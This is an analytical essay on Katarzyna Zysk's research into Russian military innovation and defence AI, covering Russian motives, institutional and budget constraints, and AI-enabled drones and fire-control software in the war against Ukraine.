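# Katarzyna Zysk on Russian military innovation and military AI

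## Who Katarzyna Zysk is and why they think Russia sees military AI as a necessity

Katarzyna Zysk, a scholar of international relations and contemporary history, is a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies in Oslo, part of the Norwegian Defence University College. Zysk studies Russian military strategy and is one of the more regular Western writers on what the Russian armed forces want from artificial intelligence (AI). Zysk argues that Russian leaders believe they must compete in military AI, even though their political and economic system makes Russia unlikely to win. Zysk also thinks Russia can gain a good deal without winning, by adding AI to its existing weapons and methods.

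Zysk completed a doctoral thesis on NATO enlargement in 2006 and joined the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies the following year. According to the institute's *Katarzyna Zysk* profile page, Zysk was deputy director from 2017 to 2021 and has held visiting posts at Stanford, Oxford, Sciences Po in Paris and the US Naval War College. The page also lists Russian doctrine, the Russian navy, nuclear strategy, the Arctic and defence technology among Zysk's research fields. Zysk therefore comes to AI from the study of strategy, and writes more about what generals and politicians expect of the technology than about how algorithms work.

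Zysk's first main text on technology is an article on Russian defence innovation in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, published online in December 2020 and in print in 2021, in a special issue that Zysk co-edited. It covers "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR) technologies, Zysk's umbrella term for AI, quantum computing, big data, autonomous systems, hypersonic missiles and the like. A chapter on military research for a Chatham House report followed in September 2021. *Is Russia a threat in emerging and disruptive technologies?* (Zysk 2022), a policy brief for the NATO Defense College, switches to the term NATO countries use for much the same group, emerging and disruptive technologies (EDT). Zysk's longest work on AI alone is *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a 2023 study for the Defense AI Observatory at the Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. A chapter in a 2024 Springer volume updates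 it.

### Sources and their limits

Zysk works from open sources, many of them in Russian: presidential decrees and speeches, defence ministry publications, interviews with officials and officers, military journals, and newspapers both close to the government and independent of it. In the 2021 article, Zysk acknowledges the limits of these sources. The Russian state keeps many projects secret through planning, development and testing, and outsiders learn of them from occasional leaks. Officials also announce some programmes to send a signal, and the hardware does not always match the rhetoric. To address these problems, Zysk compares unconnected sources inside and outside the government.

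In Russia that remedy has a weakness, because officials repeat the president and so their statements are not independent observations. When German Gref, the head of the state-owned bank Sberbank and a major figure in Russian AI policy, forecast large gains from AI in 2022, Zysk described him as "echoing" Vladimir Putin. Some of the technical detail also comes from the defence ministry's Zvezda media group. Such sources are good evidence of what the leadership wants people to hear, but weaker evidence of what a given official believes, and weaker still as evidence that a weapon works.

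### What Russian officials mean by AI

The national AI strategy that Putin signed in October 2019 defines AI as "technological solutions capable of mimicking human cognition" and performing intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The Russian military dictionary gives a more concrete definition, describing a complex of cybernetic devices that takes over human mental work. The devices search for, recognise and analyse information, recommend decisions, and can create and issue commands automatically. According to Zysk, the Russian military values AI most where commanders must decide quickly on uncertain and inconsistent data.

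Taken literally, the dictionary entry would cover a lot of fairly old equipment, but Russian military writers distinguish between two terms. *Avtomatizatsiya*, automation, refers to systems that follow fixed rules or are remotely controlled, as well as semi-autonomous weapons. *Intellektualizatsiya*, "intellectualisation", refers to systems that use machine learning and related techniques to adapt, improve themselves and make decisions in fast-changing situations, much as a person would. Zysk takes the distinction from Anna Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and from a 2021 review for the NATO Defense College, in which Anya Fink summarised an article by the Russian military theorist V. Burenok. In the article, Burenok complained of a "fashionable tendency" in Russian media and military writing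 to mix such things up.

The P-700 Granit, an anti-ship cruise missile that entered service in 1983, shows how automation gets mixed up with AI. The Russian news site Gazeta.ru reported in 2021 that the missile's on-board computer used AI algorithms, but Zysk lists it under automation. Zysk also lists the Don-2N radar station near Moscow there. The station automatically detects incoming nuclear warheads, passes the data to the launchers of anti-missile systems and offers options for action. Zysk considers Russia's automation more advanced than its machine learning because Russia has built machines of this kind since Soviet times.

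Puranen and Kukkola (2025) make the same distinction in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*. They write that Russia's most developed automated command systems are expert systems, which use predefined rules and static algorithms and do not learn. So when a Russian official or newspaper says a weapon has AI, we can't tell from that alone whether it contains any machine learning.

### Hope, fear and the wider economy

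Zysk's account of Russian motives starts with Russia's weakness relative to the West. In July 2012, shortly before parliament voted on a new agency for high-risk military research, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitrii Rogozin said that after twenty years of stagnation Russia would find it hard to catch up with Western weapons development "the ordinary way". According to Zysk, the Russian authorities acknowledge that matching the United States and NATO weapon for weapon would take a long time with the resources Russia has. They hope for a quicker route. AI could serve as a force multiplier, making existing forces more effective without replacing them, and could strengthen asymmetric means, which avoid an opponent's strengths and exploit its weaknesses.

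Putin argued in 2021 that AI could bring a qualitative breakthrough in hypersonic weapons, lasers and robotics. In the Chatham House chapter, Zysk cites Vitaly Davydov, deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI), the agency created after the 2012 vote. Davydov thought robots would eventually replace soldiers because they could act faster, more precisely and more selectively.

Russia fears that an adversary will get ahead in military AI. Zysk attributes to Putin, and to Gennadii Osipov of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the view that AI could give an adversary enough of an advantage to win a conflict before it had officially begun. In the Russian military literature that Puranen and Kukkola reviewed, the side with better AI gains information superiority, meaning that it understands the situation and makes decisions sooner than its opponent, and manipulates what its opponent believes.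 It may achieve this in the opening days of a war or in peacetime. Information superiority then makes air superiority possible, which frees ground forces to deal with any remaining resistance.

Some of these writers also expect AI to make it feasible to destroy a country's nuclear forces (a disarming strike) or its leadership (a decapitating strike) before it can respond. This would worry a Russian planner most, because Moscow has treated the strategic balance with the United States as a top priority since the end of the Cold War, and that balance depends on Russia being able to strike back.

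Zysk bases the claim that AI could pose an existential threat to Russia on a 2022 article by Lieutenant General A.V. Sergeantov and two other officers. This is only one article, but its views do not seem unusual. The American research organisation CNA translated it in *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) and found that it reflected much of the thinking among Russian military writers at the time. Zysk also sees present-day concern about disruptive technology as a continuation of the thinking of Soviet theorists, who counted three technological revolutions in modern warfare (mechanisation, nuclear weapons and information technology).

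Russian leaders also have economic reasons to pursue AI. Putin has said AI could add 1.2% a year to global growth in the coming decades, twice the effect information technology had at the start of the century. Gref put the possible gain for Russia at an extra 1% of GDP as early as 2025. Russian leaders have long expected military modernisation to stimulate the civilian economy, and in 2016 Putin ordered the defence industry to raise the civilian and dual-use share of its output from 16.8% to 30% by 2025 and 50% by 2030.

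Zysk does not share these hopes and writes that it is unclear whether Gref's forecast took the war in Ukraine and the sanctions into account. Zysk also sees no evidence that the authorities have considered how differently innovation works under a political and legal system so unlike the American one they are partly copying. Putin's figure covers the whole world and does not show how much of the growth would reach Russia.

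Zysk reasons that rivals will develop military AI whatever Russia does. If Russia stays out, it loses its best chance of narrowing the gap with them, and the gap keeps widening. A wide enough gap would endanger the strategic balance. This is why Zysk writes in the 2021 article that joining the race seems "less of a choice than an existential necessity". In a 2018 address to parliament, Putin described a technological wave that some countries will ride, and said that those that fail to will "be submerged and drown".

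Zysk's argument depends more on Russia's fear of defeat without military AI than on its hope of gaining an advantage from it. A government that only hoped for an advantage could decide that the technology was too expensive, but one that expects to lose without it will keep going after disappointing results, and probably after a decade without progress. Zysk's reading therefore implies that setbacks alone will not make Moscow give up.

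### Declared and actual priorities

Leaders' speeches about AI are weak evidence of their priorities, because speeches are easy to make and have several audiences. Putin's best-known remark on the subject, from September 2017, was that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Puranen and Kukkola mention an argument by the scholar Julian Nocetti that Putin was responding to China's announcement of its own AI plan. If Nocetti is right, the remark had as much to do with status as with any military calculation. The defence ministry's working idea of AI also sounds more modest than Putin's. According to the Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, from 2023, the ministry treats AI as a tool for making decisions and managing uncrewed vehicles, with a human in the loop.

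Russian media reported in 2020 that Moscow had severely cut the budget of the federal AI project. If the government saw AI as a matter of national survival, one would expect it to protect that funding when money was short. The cut counts against the strongest version of Zysk's claim but does not refute it, because the project was civilian. Spending on defence AI (the use of AI by armed forces, from data analysis to drones) is secret and scattered across many weapons programmes, so outsiders cannot tell from budgets how highly Moscow ranks it.

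There is also stronger evidence than speeches. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that federal, regional and sector strategies consistently name AI and unmanned systems as priorities, most often in civilian or dual-use terms. According to Puranen and Kukkola, AI also became a declared priority of the state armament programme for 2027–2033, a procurement plan. Russia has steadily opposed any binding treaty against lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without human intervention. Zysk says one reason is Russia's worry that restrictions would slow it down in the race. That fits the argument that Russia sees military AI as a necessity, although opposing a treaty requires very little of Russia.

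However, poor results are very weak evidence about motive. Kiselev (2026) states in the title that *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, but a country's leaders can sincerely believe they have to compete even when the country is far behind.

Puranen and Kukkola's study is the closest check on Zysk's reading of Russian military thought. They reviewed Russian military and security journals from January 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven core assumptions about AI and war. They cite Zysk, so the two accounts are not wholly independent, but they did their own reading in Russian. Much of what they found agrees with Zysk's account of Russian hopes and fears about AI. Russian authors present AI as both a decisive opportunity and a critical threat, and believe that falling behind would endanger national security and sovereignty.

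Zysk's account matches Russian writing less closely on asymmetry. Puranen and Kukkola name her among the Western scholars who think Russia regards AI as an asymmetric answer to Western strength. They note that Russian authors seldom say this outright but imply it instead, for instance by claiming that AI can neutralise an opponent's military power for a fairly small investment. Zysk's 2021 article describes AI as a cheaper way to compete asymmetrically with the United States, citing a single piece from a Russian defence weekly. The idea of a shortcut is well documented from Rogozin onward, but calling it an asymmetric strategy is partly a reasonable interpretation by outsiders.

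Several of the Russian authors also give a domestic motive, which is less prominent in Zysk's account. They want AI to protect and control Russia's own information space and to influence people through it. A government with that aim would have a reason to invest in AI even if it felt no threat from NATO.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) judged Russian thinking about AI consistent with that of other major powers facing a more complex battlefield and rapid technological change. American and Chinese planners also fear coming second. In Zysk's account, Russia differs in starting with weaker conventional forces and less money than the rivals it measures itself against.

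Puranen and Kukkola warn that the debates in Russian military journals do not entirely match how the defence ministry and the armed forces prepare for war. While theorists wrote about intelligent machines and victory through information, the military kept planning and building weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence.

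## Why Zysk thinks Russia's ambitions exceed its capability

In the 2021 article, Zysk argues that Russia has changed how it develops military technology, but not enough to catch up with the United States and China. The government has set up new research centres and invited civilian scientists and companies into defence work. But it has done little about the conditions they work in, which include a dominant state sector, weak courts, corruption and heavy bureaucratic control.

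### A state-led model with borrowed parts

Commercial firms now drive much of the innovation that armed forces want, most clearly in AI. In the 2021 Chatham House chapter, Zysk calls Russia an outlier among major powers because the state still directs military innovation from the top and pays for most of it. The public sector makes up about 70% of the Russian economy. The government knows it needs civilian expertise and has tried to bring it in without giving up control.

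Russia has copied other countries. Its joint platforms for military and civilian researchers follow an American pattern. Zysk says its science parks may also be partly modelled on China's, which have links to large military universities.

Russians often compare the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI) to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Zysk calls FPI's record mixed. Some of its most widely publicised early projects had begun elsewhere. The space corporation Roskosmos had developed the Fedor robot, Soviet scientists had experimented with liquid breathing since the 1980s, and the Rubin design bureau had developed robots for exploring the continental shelf. FPI later took on newer projects, including Marker, an unmanned ground vehicle begun in 2018. The defence ministry reported that FPI had 40 projects under way in 2020, but that figure does not measure how many produced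 a usable weapon.

Era, the defence ministry's technology park at Anapa, has a more directly military purpose. Putin created it by decree in June 2018 to bring scientists, arms manufacturers and private companies together on one campus and turn discoveries into weapons faster. The plan was to assemble some 2,000 military scientists there. An AI laboratory followed in September 2019. According to official data, Era had 257 partner organisations, of which 80% were defence firms, 18% scientific institutions and 2% non-profit organisations.

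That breakdown has no separate category for civilian companies, though Era's partner list includes a few, such as the solar-panel manufacturer Hevel and the cybersecurity company Rostelecom-Solar. Era was supposed to open the defence sector to outsiders, but four-fifths of its partners came from within that sector.

Era has also grown more slowly than planned. Some of its staff come from "scientific companies", military research units made up of conscripts. The ministry planned to move 20 of these units to Era by 2020, but Zysk reports that it had moved only eight by 2022.

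Central direction also did not guarantee that the armed forces got what they needed. Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, then head of the defence ministry's innovation directorate, said in 2014 that industry had built many robots without considering the services' requirements. Zysk describes the results as largely useless. The directorate has since begun asking military commands what they want and sending its staff to exercises. Its network now includes more than 1,200 organisations, and Zysk leaves open whether the ministry can keep track of them all.

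### How the constraints work

When the state pays for research, officials choose the projects, and Zysk thinks they are more likely to apply political criteria than to pick the most competitive ideas. State companies that can count on government money also have little reason to take risks. Zysk cites an estimate that labour productivity in Russia's state-owned companies is more than 30% below the national average.

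The same system makes projects easy to start and hard to finish. Putin can found a technology park with a signature, but the people working there then face red tape and corruption.

Weak property rights put off the private inventors and investors the government hopes to attract, because they cannot rely on the courts to protect their patents or companies. The state has also taken over, punished or banned internet companies that did not comply with its demands, and Zysk expects this to discourage investors further.

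Competition weakened again in 2022, when many foreign technology companies left Russia. German Gref of Sberbank said that no Russian company could maintain the earlier level of competition, and that without competition there is no innovation. This remark is better evidence than Gref's growth forecasts because it does not flatter the government.

Leonid Gokhberg, who directs a statistics institute at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, attributes Russia's stagnating innovation more to inefficient spending than to a shortage of money. If he is right, bigger budgets alone would not close the gap between Russia's ambitions and its capability.

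Russia is also short of qualified staff. According to Zysk's figures, from lectures given in 2016 and 2018, highly qualified employees in the defence industry were on average over 50, about 70% of research staff with doctorates were over 60, and fewer than 4% of specialists were under 30. An adviser to the defence ministry said that more than half of the industry's 1,300 enterprises lacked personnel. An ageing workforce can keep improving a missile family it has known for decades, but it is poorly suited to machine learning, where many of the methods are recent.

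Emigration makes the shortage worse. In a 2019 poll by the Levada Centre, more than half of Russians aged 18 to 24 said they were considering leaving for good. Fewer people will leave than say they are considering it, but many IT specialists did leave after the invasion of Ukraine, and more followed when mobilisation began in September 2022. The government has offered research funding, labour-market incentives and simpler rules for hiring foreigners. Zysk doubts these measures will make much difference while the government grows more repressive and the economy worsens.

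Russia also relied on foreign components. Anatolii Serdyukov, defence minister from 2007 to 2012, bought Israeli drones and French assault ships partly to save years of development at home. His successor, Sergei Shoigu, largely reversed the policy in 2013 because he feared dependence on foreign technology. Sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 then restricted Russia's access to German diesel engines and Western electronics before it had substitutes.

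Chips are the most important components for AI. Nvidia, whose processors power many AI products, suspended sales to Russia after the 2022 invasion. The Ministry of Digital Development said in January 2023 that sanctions had not affected Russian AI, because most algorithms are open-source and free to download. But a developer who downloads an algorithm still needs processors to train a large model with it. Russia has turned to China for parts, but American export controls limit what China itself can obtain.

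A July 2025 study by the Kyiv School of Economics, summarised in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, found that Russia's arms industry was still critically dependent on foreign suppliers. The finding also implies that supplies were still arriving. Sanctions had made components harder to get but had not cut Russia off.

### What the budgets show

FPI had a budget of USD 50–60 million a year, while DARPA had USD 3.4 billion in 2019, roughly 60 times as much. Converting roubles into dollars exaggerates the gap, because Russian engineers cost less. Even if each dollar bought three times as much research in Russia, DARPA would still have had about 20 times FPI's resources.

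FPI's funding was also unpredictable. According to Zysk, its budget fell from 3.8 billion roubles in 2013 to 3.3 billion in 2014. The government planned to raise it to 4.5 billion a year in 2015–2016 but instead cut it by 10%. The decree that created Era required FPI to pay for part of Era's main projects, so Era was not an independent source of money.

The government made larger cuts to civilian AI. In 2020 it reduced the federal AI project's four-year budget from 124.8 billion roubles to 27.7 billion. It also scaled back its AI roadmap, a plan Sberbank had drawn up in 2019 for developing the technology. The table compares the original roadmap with the December 2022 version; the yearly averages are Zysk's totals divided by the number of years.

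| Source of money | 2019 roadmap, four years | 2022 roadmap, seven years | Change in yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | RUB 56.8 billion (14.2 billion a year) | RUB 24.6 billion (3.5 billion a year) | −75% |
| Outside the state budget | RUB 334 billion (83.5 billion a year) | RUB 111 billion (15.9 billion a year) | −81% |

The 56.8 billion was an estimate of what Russia would need, so the table shows lowered ambitions more than funding cuts. The forecast for the domestic market in AI technology fell even further, from 160 billion roubles to 14 billion. These figures predate the 2024 update to the national AI strategy. They show how the government reacted to the first year of wartime sanctions and may not reflect what it spends on AI now.

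They are also civilian figures, and Zysk does not know whether military AI spending followed the same course. Total military spending, by contrast, increased. Zysk reports that the planned share of the state budget for the military and security services rose from 24% in 2022 to about 33% in 2023. In the draft budget for 2026 it was 38%, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 40% of Russian budget earmarked for military and police* (2025).

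The growth has not been steady. Cooper's *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (2026) puts total military spending at about 16 trillion roubles in 2025, or 7.5% of GDP, with a planned fall to 14.9 trillion in 2026, partly from savings on weapons purchases. In mid-2025, Putin said Russia planned to cut defence spending over the next three years. But the government now wants to spend 17.1 trillion roubles on defence in 2027, 27% more than it had originally budgeted, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises 2027 Military Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show* (2026). Interfax's *РФ планирует выделить на национальную оборону в 2027-2029 гг. более 50 трлн* (2026) gives 16.6 trillion for 2028 and 16.3 trillion for 2029. These sums cover only the budget's "National defence" chapter, which is narrower than Cooper's total and stood at 12.93 trillion in the draft 2026 budget.

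The roadmap's state funding is 3.5 billion roubles a year, which Russia would spend on defence in under two hours at the 2027 rate. The defence ministry could therefore make up for the civilian cuts many times over. It is unknown whether it has done so, and the same money is also needed for soldiers' pay, ammunition and replacement equipment.

Large budgets do not always reach the companies doing the work. A source at a company in defence procurement told The Moscow Times (2025) that state orders had risen significantly, but advances were still low and final payments still late. Combined with high interest rates, this left some plants chronically short of cash.

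### What counts in Russia's favour

Zysk also sees advantages in the Russian system. Support from Putin and the military leadership helps overcome resistance in the armed forces, which, like most large bureaucracies, tend to avoid change. In 2021 the defence ministry created an AI department because it seemed to be doing too little to put AI into practice. Zysk also credits Russia with being willing to take risks and experiment. Hypersonic missiles, which Russia has pursued consistently since the 1980s, show that the state-led model can succeed when it concentrates on one field for decades.

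The state also has easy access to data. The 2019 AI strategy gives state bodies priority in using big data, and the 2022 roadmap requires Russia's regions to collect anonymised data for training AI systems. Zysk sees this as an advantage an authoritarian government gains from weak data protection. The data probably helps most with surveillance and propaganda, since records about Russian citizens would do little to train a drone to recognise a Ukrainian vehicle.

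Zysk expects ethical concerns to slow Russia very little. Russia adopted a code of ethics for AI in 2021, but it consists of recommendations and covers only civilian uses. Russia opposes a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), yet it says at the United Nations that losing meaningful human control over such weapons would be unacceptable. It also argues that nobody can define "meaningful" without politicising the question.

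In July 2022 Russian representatives went further and argued that such weapons do not act out of revenge, panic, prejudice or fear, and that their greater accuracy could reduce strikes on civilians. Zysk calls the argument about civilians "shallow" given Russia's systematic attacks on civilians in Ukraine.

Russia's position keeps its legal options open, but the country is short of the chips and engineers needed to build the weapons. Of the advantages Zysk lists, support from Russia's leaders probably matters most, because they can direct scarce people and parts to a few projects.

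### Can the forecast be tested?

Zysk concluded in 2021 that Russia was unlikely to become a global leader in Fourth Industrial Revolution technologies, but that a breakthrough "cannot be excluded" because such technologies may not develop in a straight line. The 2023 study likewise concludes that Russia is unlikely to lead in AI "under current circumstances". Neither text gives a probability or a date.

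This forecast is almost impossible to refute, because Zysk expects Russia to stay behind but allows that it could suddenly leap ahead. Russia's failure to lead in AI also wouldn't do much to confirm Zysk's explanation, because few countries could lead even with good courts and no sanctions.

Zysk expects Russia to upgrade existing weapons gradually, so a series of successful new designs from FPI or Era would count against the argument. Zysk also expects innovation to suffer across the economy. Russia rose from 62nd to 43rd in the Global Innovation Index between 2013 and 2016, then fell to 47th by 2020. It ranked 59th of 133 countries in 2024 (Boulègue 2025, *Russia’s struggle to modernize its military industry*). The decline fits Zysk's expectation, but the index covers whole economies and cannot separate the effects of old institutional faults from those of war and sanctions.

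In the 2021 article, Zysk used a theory in which armed forces change because their leaders push them, because they imitate others, or because of an external shock. Zysk found clear evidence of pressure from leaders and of imitation, but less evidence of a shock. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then provided one. In the 2023 study, Zysk treats the war as both a drain on Russian research and a reason to speed it up, but still concludes that Russia is unlikely to lead.

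### Stagnation and "good enough" weapons

Zysk wrote in 2021 that Russia had stopped the decline in its innovation and partly rebuilt its capacity. Boulègue is more pessimistic in a July 2025 Chatham House paper, describing the arms industry as in "regression" and expecting "innovation stagnation" under the next state armament programme. Boulègue also calls Russian military research "degraded science", a phrase from a 2017 article in a Russian defence weekly, and blames the loss of scientists and declining technical education.

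Boulègue is also more pessimistic about AI, describing it as severely underfunded and held back by shortages of chips and specialists. In Boulègue's account, Russian designers have little trouble producing new ideas and blueprints, but factories struggle to turn a design into a working system and build it in quantity. Zysk puts more weight on a further step, changing the armed forces' doctrine and organisation to use the technology.

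Boulègue cites Zysk repeatedly, and both contributed to the 2021 Chatham House report. Their agreement on centralisation, corruption and weak links with civilian research therefore adds less support than agreement between independent researchers would.

However, Boulègue's standard for Russian weapons has shifted. In *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021), Boulègue wrote that Russian technology needed only to be "good enough" to contest the conventional advantage of more advanced opponents. In 2025, Boulègue judged it good enough to sustain the war against Ukraine, but did not think it would let Russia compete with NATO or China in the long run.

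Even so, Boulègue does not predict collapse. The 2025 paper calls the industry's problems "not insurmountable" and notes that the industry recovered from the decay of the 1990s. In December 2025 Boulègue told The Moscow Times that the industry had not reached a tipping point and that Russia could sustain its military machine at current levels or higher.

Boulègue thinks that lifting sanctions would significantly boost Russia's military modernisation, while tightening them could eventually make the technological gap too wide to close. Zysk's argument implies that lifting them would do less for innovation, because corruption, political selection of projects and weak property rights were already holding Russia back before 2014. Imported chips would help Russian developers quickly, but those developers would still work for the same ministries and state companies.

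## Russian defence AI in the war against Ukraine

In the 2023 study, Zysk lists the obstacles to Russian innovation in military AI, but says current developments suggest they are not enough to dismiss Russia's ambitions.

Zysk argues that Russia mostly adds AI to weapons and methods it already has, while trying a few "risky projects" with novel weapons and materials. She calls AI-enabled systems a force multiplier because they make existing drones and guns more effective. An army can, for example, put a better seeker on a drone it already mass-produces or give its gunners software that locates targets faster. It can do this without leading the world in AI research, because the upgrade only has to work against the opponent it is fighting.

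Chatham House's *Military applications of artificial intelligence* (2021), a chapter in the same report as Zysk's, describes the Russian approach similarly. Russians mostly discuss AI as "enablers and amplifiers" of established ways of fighting, an approach the chapter calls evolutionary, not revolutionary.

Russia started from a low base. In the 2021 article, Zysk noted that as of May 2020 its armed forces still lacked assault drones.

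### Claims and observed use in Zysk's account

Much of the evidence in Zysk's 2023 study and 2024 chapter comes from Russian announcements. According to official sources, the defence ministry's innovation directorate was supporting over 500 projects in September 2022 and planned to complete 222 of them that year. Officials also said that Russia had tested more than 600 weapons and other pieces of equipment in Syria. These figures don't show how many of the projects or tested items used AI, or how well they worked.

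Command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces, is one of the priorities Zysk lists. The main joint command post is the National Defence Management Centre, established in 2014. Its designers wanted it to receive information from the lowest-level units and pass the analysed results directly to strategic commanders, according to CNA researchers quoted in The Strategist's *What's happened to Russia's much-vaunted battlefield AI?*. Zysk writes that the centre "reportedly" applies AI to this work. Russia was also developing ISBU, a command system meant to assess the situation and propose courses of action, and reportedly first tried it in the Tsentr-2019 exercise. The evidence for both systems is official or second-hand, and Zysk cites no observed use of ISBU in combat.

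Officials said Russia had more than 100 types of unmanned vehicle at various stages from research to service. The 2024 chapter names two loitering munitions, the KUB-LA and the Lancet-3. These drones circle an area until they find a target, then destroy themselves in striking it. Their manufacturer, ZALA Aero, claims that the KUB-LA can use AI to select and engage targets. The Lancet-3 is supposed to find and destroy a target without human guidance. Russia's use of the Lancet in Ukraine is well documented, but in 2024 there were still only claims that it could operate autonomously.

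Zysk's example of AI in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an opponent's radios and radars, is the RB-109A Bylina. The system is designed to collect large amounts of signal data and use AI to decide what to jam first. Zysk gives no instance of it doing this in battle.

Russia carried out about 800 cyberattacks on Ukrainian targets in the first five weeks of the invasion, according to reporting Zysk cites, and Ukrainian preparation and American help limited the damage. The count does not show that AI played a part in any of these attacks. Russia.Post's *Frontline AI* describes using AI to analyse data stolen in cyberattacks as a key area of Russian development.

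Some of the clearest examples of AI use in the 2023 study come from propaganda. Russia used AI to generate texts, fake images and fake social media users, and a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender.

### How the war pulls both ways

Zysk writes that the war drains Russian research but also makes AI more urgent, because AI looks like a way to compensate for Russia's heavy losses of soldiers and equipment. In December 2022 Putin told the defence ministry's board that the most effective weapons were those that operated quickly and almost automatically. He wanted information from drones to reach every soldier in the near future.

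These two effects probably work at different speeds. A government can shift its remaining chips and programmers to drones within months, but the loss of young scientists does damage over many years. Rapid progress at the front is therefore compatible, for now, with long-term decline.

The 2024 chapter gives more weight to Russian resilience than the 2023 study did. It reports that Russia had evaded sanctions well enough to double its pre-invasion production of missiles and tanks. It also mentions a supercomputer that Moscow State University launched in August 2023, partly to train large AI models. Tank production is weak evidence about AI, but the supercomputer suggests that Russia could still obtain some advanced computing equipment. Zysk also found "clear patterns" of learning in the Russian military, after a slow start.

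Zysk's overall assessment in both the 2023 study and the 2024 chapter is that Russian defence AI is in the "early stages of maturity". In the 2023 study, she bases this on how few AI-enabled systems Russia had deployed. She writes in both texts that Russia must change its doctrine as well as its equipment to take full advantage of AI, and in the 2024 chapter she adds that its force structures and recruitment must change too. Zysk thought the war had exposed a good deal of institutional conservatism.

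### From one grand command system to small tools

Most of the developments that test this verdict came after Zysk wrote it. Kateryna Bondar covers them in two studies for CSIS. The one on command systems, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, finds that Russia no longer prioritises a single system linking every sensor, commander and weapon. Work on that idea began in the early 2000s. The defence ministry assigned the work to Soviet-era institutes that were good at building missiles but poor at software and still gathered users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires.

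Russia reportedly used an earlier system for front-line units, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, in the Kavkaz-2016 exercise and had it in production by 2018. In the field, its data links were unreliable and it had little resistance to jamming. The ISBU trial of 2019 therefore calls for caution, because success in an exercise is weak evidence that a system will work in the field.

Russian soldiers in Ukraine made do with civilian software. They planned routes and marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat platform for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, and in early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware circulated among the troops. Volunteers and civilian engineers wrote replacements, and the armed forces adopted the ones that worked.

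The most important of these is Glaz/Groza. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz works out the target's coordinates from the drone's telemetry and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. An officer passes the result to the gun crew. The operator then marks where the first round lands, and Groza calculates a correction. According to CSIS, this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, and by August 2025 the software was in fairly wide use. It is a good example of a force multiplier because it makes the existing guns and shells more effective.

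Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's new Unmanned Systems Forces, says that unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80% of all fire missions. He has an interest in making the new branch look important, but Ukraine's commander-in-chief also gives a high figure. Oleksandr Syrskyi attributes up to 70% of losses of weapons and equipment in the war to drones, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. One figure measures fire missions and the other measures losses. Neither measures the use of AI, because human pilots still steer many of these drones.

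Zysk's attention to the National Defence Management Centre and ISBU now looks dated, since the most tangible progress has come at the bottom of the hierarchy. Even so, Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were roughly 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in systems for managing drones. This is fairly strong evidence because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

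The defence ministry has since tried to catch up. In mid-2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of the damage done by drones. It stores footage under each operator's personal number, which makes results harder to falsify, and the footage can train AI models. In August 2025 Belousov announced Svod, a system meant to give front-line units a shared picture of the battlefield. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was new or a reworking of earlier projects.

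Russian military assessments also suggest that Russia's machine vision has moved beyond the early stages, while its AI for text has not. On the nine-point scale of technological readiness, they rate AI for images and sound at 6 to 9, which means that some of it is ready for use in the field. They rate AI for text at only 1 to 3. Documents take up more than 55% of the time that commanders and their staffs spend planning and running missions, so Russia's AI is weakest in an area where it could save a lot of work.

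### How autonomous are the drones?

Bondar's other study for CSIS compares manufacturers' promises with wreckage and battlefield behaviour. The Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone made by Kronshtadt, falls furthest short of its maker's claims. Kronshtadt advertised AI assistance for the drone's operators and, from 2021, swarms of cooperating drones. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot Orions down, and specialists who examined the remains found none of the advanced onboard computers that such AI would normally need. CSIS found no public evidence that the swarms had been fielded. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

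The claim that the Lancet could find and hit targets alone remains unproven more than two years after Zysk reported it. ZALA Aero reportedly retrained its neural networks on more and better data, and one operator described a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. However, Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a sea drone thought that a person was steering the Lancet to the end.

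AI has spread more widely through the Molniya, a much cruder drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers designed it in garage workshops, and the government then paid for mass production. The operator picks a target and locks on, and a simple machine-vision system follows it through the camera. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone completes the attack without the operator. The first model cost about $300, and versions with better optics and satellite links cost about $5,000, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

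All mass-produced versions of the Molniya carry this basic guidance, so Zysk's description of deployment as limited is out of date, at least for cheap strike drones. It is less clear how much the guidance helps, because CSIS gives no hit rates and the launch figures do not show how often a drone lost its link and still struck its target.

The V2U goes furthest towards autonomy. It carries an Nvidia computing module and a neural network trained to recognise objects, which let it search for and choose targets. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communications, so no operator could have steered them or called them off. On this basis, CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

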